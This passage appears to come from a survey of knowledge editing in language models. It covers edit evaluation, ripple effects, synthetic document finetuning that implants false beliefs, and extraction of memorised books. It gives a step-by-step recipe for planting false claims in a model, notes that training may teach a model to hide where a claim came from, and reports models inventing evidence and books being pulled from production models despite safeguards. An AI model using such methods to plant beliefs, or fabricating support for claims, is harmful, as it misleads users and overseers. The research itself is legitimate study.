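In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, kept those that a model got wrong, and edited in the right answers one at a time, starting from the original model each time. When the edited copies of Llama 2 7B answered the questions in the ordinary way, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with around 96% in typical published results.

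With the usual scoring, the same methods averaged 95.6% on the new questions across three models, so the questions were not the main reason for the drop. Two features of that scoring inflate the results. For example, the correct answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which for simplicity we can treat as three tokens, one per name.

The first feature is teacher forcing, which means that the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and an edited model starts with "Albert". That token is wrong, but the tester replaces it with "Wilhelm" before asking for the next one. The model may then get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and score two out of three. Without that help, it would have continued from "Albert" and probably named somebody else.

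The second feature is truncation, which means the tester reads only as many tokens as the correct answer contains. One edited model answered this question with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, but a tester who stops reading after three tokens sees a perfect answer.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each change in scoring on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it, and the figures are percentages. FT-M is a form of finetuning, and WISE keeps its edits in a second memory.

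| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Prompt includes instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model grades the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The last step lowers the scores the most. Some of these answers were correct until the model added something irrelevant or false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". That is a serious fault for a user, but it doesn't mean the model lacks the new fact, so the 38.5% average probably understates how often the edits put the fact into the weights. The average is also pulled down by GRACE, a side-memory method that scored only 1.2%, while ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

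### Is "not" enough to change the answer?

After an edit, a model can answer the original question correctly without having learned what the new fact means. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compares editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda until the classifier labels it a gibbon. The noise has nothing to do with gibbons but happens to produce the label the attacker chose.

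An editing algorithm searches for a small change to the weights that makes the model produce a chosen answer. Its objective rewards that answer but includes no questions about the same subject for which the answer would be wrong. Suppose the edit is meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Merely linking her name to the word "English" would satisfy the objective as well as changing what the model represents about her language.

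Liu and colleagues looked for such links by negating the prompts. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. A model that had learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The table shows how often models edited with MEMIT favoured or produced the new answer.

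| Dataset and model | Scoring | Plain prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B | New answer more probable than old | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B | Exact match | 93.4% | 72.2% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | Exact match | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 8B | Exact match | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The first row makes editing look worst, but it uses the looser measure. With exact matching, "not" makes a difference of 20 to 30 points on CounterFact and nearly eliminates the new answer on WikiCounterfact. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with that last row.

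The experiment also lacks a control. Language models may handle such prompts badly even without an edit, and critics of the early fill-in-the-blank tests had complained that negation made models' answers inconsistent. A control would give the unedited model the same negated prompt and count how often it names French, the answer it would give to the plain prompt. Liu and colleagues don't report that figure, so it's unclear how much of the 69% or 72% comes from editing and how much the model would have got wrong anyway.

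Another of their experiments is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how well the model understands negated prompts. They edited the models with denials, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then prompted them without the negation. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the model answered with the word the edit had denied in 81.5% of CounterFact cases. This is unsurprising, because MEMIT takes its key at the subject's name, before the model has processed "is not", and its search for a new value doesn't account for the negation.

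Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, 98.2% of Llama 3's completions gave the new answer, but the model labeled only 64.6% of the new statements true. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. The scores exclude statements that a model labeled true both before and after the edit.

This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts learned in ordinary training are also often available in one question format but not in another.

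### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it, as an update to a database would. It has 5,000 edits, some of them recent real changes and others false facts. Each comes with questions about facts no more than two steps away from the edited one. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the six kinds of test look like this:

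| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Composition through the object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Composition through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject alias | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
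| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

A database handles the two compositions with joins. It passes the first test only if someone has declared that being a sibling works both ways, and the fourth only if both names lead to the same key. Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models, and the methods did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best.

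Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, used longer chains of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits the answer is Emeryville, the home of Pixar, and afterwards it should be Beijing.

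The test used only chains of facts in which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately. The unedited model answered just 40.5% of the chained questions, which require combining those facts. After ROME edits, it could recall every separate fact in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, it answered 19.9% after editing, about half of the 39.5% it answered that way before. After MEMIT edits, it recalled more of the separate facts than after ROME edits but did no better on the chained questions.

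GPT-J's general difficulty with combining facts explains why it started at 40.5%, but not the further fall, which is probably due to the position of the edit. The question about WALL-E never mentions the University of Glasgow, so if the network works out the university at all, it does so too late to trigger an edit in an early layer. Writing the name down avoids this problem, as writing out "Scala" did in the earlier example.

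More recent measurements show that edits also spread to facts they should leave alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J on RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which its designers built to protect existing knowledge, had the highest rate of unwanted changes, at 71.2%.

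The damage was greater where the neighbouring facts had similar keys. Huang and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, but we would expect it from the mathematics of the linear memory. They also propose an editor that plans the new values for a whole neighbourhood of facts together and skips an edit when the plan looks unlikely to work. The editor improved their measures of propagation and preservation by at least 7%.

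### Predicting which other facts will change

Edits can also affect facts that have no logical connection to the edited one. In an example from *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), editing a political fact changes the model's answer to a question about music. A database administrator can find the records that depend on a row by following declared links. Baser and colleagues instead used the network's internal vectors to try to predict which facts an edit would affect.

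Their method, CLaRE, takes the vector $h$ at the last token of each subject's name, in the deepest of the layers that causal tracing marks as important. For facts $i$ and $j$, it calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

A high value means the model represents the two subjects in similar directions, so editing one is more likely to disturb the other, as with the overlapping keys in the toy memory.

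Baser and colleagues checked the predictions on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one, using three models and five editing methods. The rank correlation between the CLaRE value and the size of the disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. For an earlier method, which compared the gradients of the two facts, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.69.

These correlations are high partly because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbances. They also measured disturbance as a change in the model's scores or probabilities, which may be too small to change its answer. CLaRE is most useful for deciding which facts to test after an edit, or which to protect beforehand. Using it still requires a list of facts to compare, and the researchers' list had 11,427.

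### A thousand edits in a row

Facts change, so a practical editing method has to make many changes to the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and let the models answer freely, the average success rate fell to about 9%. ROME and MEMIT retained almost none of their edits. FT-M retained 40.5%, but its models answered only about 9% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE left the unrelated answers intact but retained about 2% of its edits.

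New edits also erased earlier ones. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts, and success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the rest. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, which doesn't help much when corrections arrive over time.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for this kind of damage. It rests on three assumptions:

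1. The vectors at a given layer vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, which they call dimensional collapse.
2. A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect on those vectors.
3. The directions themselves stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

Take $n$ sample vectors from the unedited model, and let $\sigma_k$ be their singular value in direction $k$, so that their typical size in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit moves a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

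$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the typical size is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An edit that adds 0.1 in both changes the first by 1% and the second by 1,000%. If $T$ such edits all push the same way, the relative change is $T$ times as large. Ren and colleagues argue that later layers then receive vectors whose geometry differs from that of any vectors they received in training, and that this can disrupt unrelated facts and reasoning.

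The models have some very weak directions. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. But "collapse" is a strong word for most of the network. In the listed layers from 5 to 25, the effective number of dimensions is 76% to 80% of the total.

It is less certain that a large relative change makes answers worse, since later layers might make little use of a direction in which the vectors hardly vary. Ren and colleagues accept that a large $R_k$ doesn't by itself mean the model will fail. For MEMIT, they found a correlation of −0.96 between the typical relative change and success on the edits, but for AlphaEdit it was only −0.20, which is not statistically significant. Distortion and damage both grow as edits accumulate, so even the strong correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues also measured the weak directions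 and found that they drift rapidly, so the third assumption fails over long series of edits. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems right.

### Retrieval as a yardstick

Ren and colleagues also compared weight editing with SCR, a simple retrieval method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. SCR outperformed every method that altered the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a series of edits.

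| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Questions that follow from the edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Scores in the third column should be compared with the unedited model's score in the first row. AlphaEdit's 8% on unrelated questions is about half the unedited model's 15.5%. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found the same problem of a low starting score in the widely used zsRE benchmark. They sampled 2,000 of its questions for measuring side effects, and the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the official answer on only about 33% of them. A wrong answer after an edit isn't evidence of damage if the model was already wrong before it. They recommend comparing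 the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using the official answers.

ROME edits also made the model worse at mathematics. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests had dropped by 2.7 points after ten edits and was close to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, accuracy hardly changed even after 100 edits. This counts against Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that weight edits consistently damage a model's core abilities, though AlphaEdit still did poorly on questions whose answers followed from the new facts.

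SCR's advantage doesn't show that its model knows the new facts any better, because the weights haven't changed and the answer is in the prompt. That may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers. But SCR makes each answer slower, whereas an edit to the existing weights adds no delay once made.

### Better results in 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 report better results for weight editing, and both let the model write its own answers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that earlier tests required the wrong kind of output. In MQuAKE-style tests, the model usually has to give the final answer straight after the question, but people use current models in conversation, where a model tends to work through the steps.

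The edited models answered chained questions, which depend on an intermediate fact, in an ordinary chat format with no special instructions. Another model graded the replies for agreement with the new facts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 before them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.0. Qwen's replies mostly got either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). In 81.3% of the correct replies, the model stated the intermediate fact before the final answer.

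An old editing method can therefore put a fact into the weights in a form that a capable model can build on, but the edits were still crude. When Ye and colleagues asked about other properties of the edited subjects after MEMIT edits, Qwen gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in about 75% of cases. When they asked about the same relation for other subjects, this happened in only about 19% of cases. The edits had tied the answer to the subject's name and only loosely to the relation, much as Liu and colleagues suspected.

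Some of that crudeness comes from engineering choices. Many editing methods use ROME's high learning rate when searching for the new value, which produces vectors much longer than the model's normal ones. Reducing the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 made MEMIT better than a more elaborate method designed to prevent this kind of overfitting.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. After Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model, it often returned to the outdated fact in its written reasoning and reached the old conclusion. The two studies used different models and questions, so it isn't clear how often each outcome would occur in practice.

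In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) introduced GLIME, a method for making long series of edits. GLIME finetunes several MLP layers on each new fact while also training the model to prefer good replies to bad ones on unrelated prompts and retraining it on a few earlier edits. It keeps each weight change at right angles to the main directions of previous changes.

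After 1,000 successive edits with GLIME on a corrected version of MQuAKE, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 83.0% of the edited prompts and 80.0% of the rewordings. The figures were 60.4% and 51.4% with AlphaEdit, and 1.4% for both with MEMIT. GLIME also stayed much more stable than AlphaEdit over 5,000 edits from another dataset. General abilities declined slightly, with accuracy on a science test falling from 80.2% to 77.2%.

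GLIME's result shows that the collapse after 1,000 edits isn't inevitable, but GLIME scored only 18.4% on chained questions, compared with 7.9% for AlphaEdit. It also needs to rehearse earlier edits, which it keeps in a separate store. Without rehearsal, its success on the edited prompts fell to 65.7%.

### What should change when one fact does?

All these scores depend on knowing which answers should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that the editing task often doesn't define them. Researchers commonly treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational thinker should adjust their beliefs in response to new information. The paper lists twelve open problems with this approach. One is that people want to be able to make any edit, although some edits have many unknown consequences.

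If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, a visitor will need euros. But the edit doesn't determine whether Seattle built the tower and then moved it, whether Paris hosted the 1962 World's Fair for which it went up, or whether Seattle now has some other landmark. Several different imaginary worlds fit the edit equally well. The same is true of the edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits keeps Prince's mother the same, but the edit doesn't specify whether Carminowe shares that mother or only a father.

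Other facts are too vague to have clear consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* cites the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, which earlier researchers had used for editing. The claim's consequences depend on what "paycheck to paycheck" means.

Even when people agree on what should follow from an edit, the edit request doesn't determine whether the model's other answers will change to match. Ye and colleagues point out that the request specifies only how the model should complete one statement. Infinitely many models could complete that statement perfectly and still give different answers to a chained question. Which of them an editor produces depends on the editor's design and settings and on what the original model has already learned.

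A database mostly avoids this problem, because changing one entry affects others only through dependencies that its designers have declared, and it has no entry about an imaginary World's Fair. A language model will answer a question about such a fair, and nobody has written down which of its answers depend on which others.

The difficulty is smaller for real changes. When a country gets a new prime minister, there are correct answers to who the prime minister's spouse is and which party governs. But an editor that receives only the new name doesn't have those other facts. Either somebody has to supply them, or the model has to store them already and connect them to the new name.

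## Does training on documents about a fact work better than editing the weights directly?

One way to supply the connected facts is to train the model on text that contains them. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents in which a chosen claim is true, and the target model trains on them much as it earlier trained on web pages. This doesn't require knowing where the model stores the fact. It implants claims more deeply than weight editing does, but it takes more compute and can disrupt unrelated knowledge.

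### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried the method on false claims, one of which is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). Their recipe has five steps:

1. Describe a world in which the claim holds. This description, the universe context, runs to several paragraphs and includes background, reasons and consequences. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter.
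2. Generate varied documents. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, thinks of specific ideas for each type, writes the documents and then revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and leave the tag out of the training loss.
4. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
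5. Finetune the chat model on the mixture with the pretraining objective.

If the tag takes up the first $m$ tokens, the loss for one document is

$$L=-\sum_{t>m}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The model never learns to produce the tag, but the tag is in the context for every later token. The model can therefore learn to bring up 450°F cakes in response to the tag, which users never type. Models trained without the tag and the web pages tended to mention the implanted subject in conversations that had little to do with it.

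The universe context can also settle consequences that an edit request leaves open before anyone writes a document. For example, it can specify whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with a small Anthropic model, or $16 with a small OpenAI one.

### How deep does the belief go?

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it maintains the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its internal vectors for the claim resemble those for true statements. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, described below.

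| Plausibility | Claims | Example | Passed as true in the strictest internal test |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | A December 2024 uprising against Assad failed | All |
| Event before that date | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air | None |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F | None |

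They compared document training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which limits weight edits to directions that barely affect other facts. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence edits.

The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. For the cake claim, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, discuss heat safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both did well, except that egregious claims carried over less reliably to practical tasks.

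Prompting worked less well than training on documents once the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning, the document-trained model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result.

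Document-trained models also kept to most claims through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. More reasoning made little difference. One answer from Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe on the network's vectors to tell true statements from false ones. The probe classified most claims implanted by prompting or by documents as true. This is weak evidence of belief, because the prompted models readily dropped the same claims.

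In the stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on all the topics but one, then tested them on the one left out. The probes recognised every subtle and egregious falsehood. But they may have been detecting traces of the training documents, which used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The model could therefore have represented the implanted claims differently from other facts without treating them as false.

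### Where document training fails

Document training worked less well for claims that were less plausible to begin with. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models also tended to reject egregious claims when shown the true and false accounts side by side.

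Contrary evidence that looked authoritative weakened belief in even plausible implanted claims. Belief dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But search results supporting the false account also shifted the original model towards it, although that model had not been trained on the claim. The drop therefore reflects how strongly search results influence models in general, as well as how firmly the claim was implanted.

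### Many consequences instead of one changed entry

An administrator can write 450°F into a database by changing one cell, and every recipe or oven program that refers to that cell then uses the new value. Document training instead starts with the recipes, oven manuals and safety leaflets that depend on the value, and adjusts the weights to predict them all.

Slocum and colleagues tested how much the variety of the documents matters. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect consequences. Rewording was enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's small models to answer direct questions about invented people, but it doesn't seem to be enough to connect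 a claim to everything that should follow from it.

The size of the weight change matters less. Slocum and colleagues normally trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of extra weights added to the existing ones, with rank 64. An adapter of rank one, the same kind of change that ROME makes to a single matrix, also implanted the claims well after ten passes through the documents. (An adapter usually changes many matrices at once, so the two aren't equivalent.)

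This makes the comparison with AlphaEdit somewhat uneven. AlphaEdit links a subject to an object, using the vector at the subject's last token as the key. In a long sentence about a referendum, that vector also carries the surrounding context, which makes it a poor key. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim didn't help. The results are good evidence that it can't implant a complicated story, but they are less informative about simple triples, such as a country's new capital.

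Unlike a database write, document training doesn't reliably remove the old value, as Qwen's remark about 350°F suggests. Labeling the documents as false doesn't reliably stop a model from learning their claims either. When Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious claims. The models learned the claims even though they could easily tell, when asked, that the documents were untrustworthy.

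### Damage to the sense of what is real

The documents often invent companies, people and products. A model should come to treat those as real, but it may also start to credit unrelated inventions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. (They had made up tavoxidine.)

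The drift was large in versions of Qwen3-14B trained on documents describing unusual AI behaviour, such as self-promotion. The probability they assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%. For Harry Potter it rose from 1% to 55%, and for made-up names it averaged 58.8%. A masked tag like the one in the recipe above reduced that average to 27.7%, but it also weakened the trained behaviour.

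Nutter and colleagues suspect that training a finished chat model on raw documents interferes with its post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They propose grafting, which means training on the documents before those stages and adding the resulting weight change $\Delta$ to the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{post}}+\Delta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta+(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

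Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after post-training. The right-hand side shows that the graft approximates training on the documents first and then repeating the post-training, without actually repeating it.

They also tested grafting on five ordinary false claims. The table's last column is the average probability of "real" for real names minus the average for made-up ones. The third row is an earlier copy of the second row's model, from when its belief in the claims first reached the grafted model's level.

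| Qwen3-14B | Belief in false claims | Capability tests | Real minus made-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Documents on chat model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Documents on base model, grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

The drift is much smaller here than in the models with unusual behaviour, whose figure in the last column fell to 31.4, so the amount of drift clearly depends on what the documents contain. In this case the loss of capability is a more serious problem than the drift, and grafting avoids nearly all of that loss. Nutter and colleagues also trained another model on documents first and then gave it real, though limited, post-training. That model showed almost no drift, which supports their suspicion about the order of training.

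### Facts that a model recalls but doesn't use

*Practical Learnings From Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that models trained with this method at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, often answered direct questions about an implanted fact correctly but did not use it in tasks where it mattered. For example, a model trained on documents saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when rewriting a program in TypeScript. Documents about both TypeScript and EU rules would give it a closer association to use.

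They also dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, to make the facts come up more readily. Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop models from mentioning the facts too often. Database users don't face this trade-off, because a query returns all the rows that match it and no others.

The generated documents contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times before Højmark and Scheurer told the generator which names and phrases to avoid. One of their models, gpt-oss-120b, ended 2% to 10% of its replies in gibberish, apparently because it was losing the ability to stop, while another, Kimi K2.5, almost never did. Some of their models' scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions also fell.

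### One model for any claim

Each new set of claims normally needs its own documents and its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace those runs with one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in a tag before each document. They excluded the tag from the loss, as in the original recipe. They then gave the model a tag containing a claim absent from its training data and asked questions about that claim.

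A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Part of that rise comes from the model no longer mentioning the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on unseen claims 30% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt only 8% of the time. After training on 40 claims with 500 documents each, these rates rose to 57% and 32%. The results were also weaker for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on about 90% of the claims, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%, so it was mostly following the tag.

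This approach did less damage to the model's ability to tell real names from invented ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938, the model trained to use the tag scored 0.842, and models trained on documents about a single claim averaged 0.620.

Changing a claim in the tag is as easy as changing a database entry because the claim is in the prompt. The weights hold only a general tendency to treat such claims as known. That tendency was less robust than a belief implanted by training on one claim. When a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the model still maintained it in 47% of conversations. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag raised this to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that such training may only teach the model to hide where the claim came from.

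Models that stuck to a claim sometimes invented evidence for it. One version of OLMo-2-7B had a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question cited Apple's own account that it started in Cupertino in 1976, the model blamed the confusion on a rebranding of the Cupertino headquarters in 2006 that never happened.

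## Does a model hold copies of its training texts, and can they be removed?

Training a model on documents stores facts in its weights, and sometimes the text itself. A model that can recite a page word for word is closer to storing a record of it than one that can only answer questions about it. When a model can recite a text, authors, courts and people named in the training data may want that text removed.

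### The probability of the next fifty tokens

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish extraction from memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Extraction means getting a training text back in the model's output. Memorisation is broader and covers any way of reconstructing the text from the model. Extracting a long, distinctive passage proves that the model memorised it, because the words could only have come from the weights, but failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorise it.

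The standard test takes 100 tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. But most software picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the passage on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the whole continuation:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

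A model's probability of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly is the product of its probabilities for each token. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the chance of getting all 50 is about one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token it is about 0.5%, and at 99% it is about 61%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if this probability, $p_z$, is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

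*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) relates this probability to the number of attempts a user makes. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

so a passage with 90% per token has an even chance of appearing within about 135 attempts.

Those attempts are unnecessary, because one run of the model over the full passage gives every probability in the product. That run uses teacher forcing, which inflated the scores of editing methods. It doesn't distort the result here, because the product is the probability that the model writes all 50 tokens without help.

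### Early findings

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which appeared in only one document. Their later study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that a model reproduces more of its training text when the model is larger, the text occurs more often in the data, or the prompt is longer. They estimated that GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

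Repetition is a plausible cause because training on each extra copy can further raise the probability of the same words. The effect of prompt length resembles the recall failures described earlier, in which a model could complete a passage but not answer a short question about it.

An average of 1% sounds reassuring to a developer and alarming to an author, and it tells neither of them about a particular book.

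### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated $p_z$ at every position. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extractable continuation.

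Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model from 2024, could continue only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages, but it had memorised effectively all of *1984*. About 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was extractable from it, or 43% if only passages with at least a 50% probability of being generated are counted. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, the extractable share was below 0.4% in every model reported.

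Popularity probably explains much of this difference, since fans and reviewers copy passages from famous books all over the web. Training choices matter too. The extractable share of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but only about 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Cooper and colleagues ran two controls that make it very unlikely the models scored well by guessing predictable prose. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended, and they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold, and in one new novel none reached a probability of even $10^{-13}$%.

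The window tests show that a book can be extracted in pieces when the tester supplies half of the text. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, with only the chapter headings supplied along the way. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

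Commercial models have safeguards meant to stop them reciting their training texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless reports recovering long stretches of books from four of them in August and September 2025. The experiments recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so these figures don't show which models had memorised more. Most of the experiments on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

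Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes continuations that differ from the original by a few edits. One passage had no measurable chance of appearing exactly as printed but an 86% chance of appearing with at most five edits. A reader would still recognise the book from a passage altered this slightly, although a database that changed even one word of a record would be faulty.

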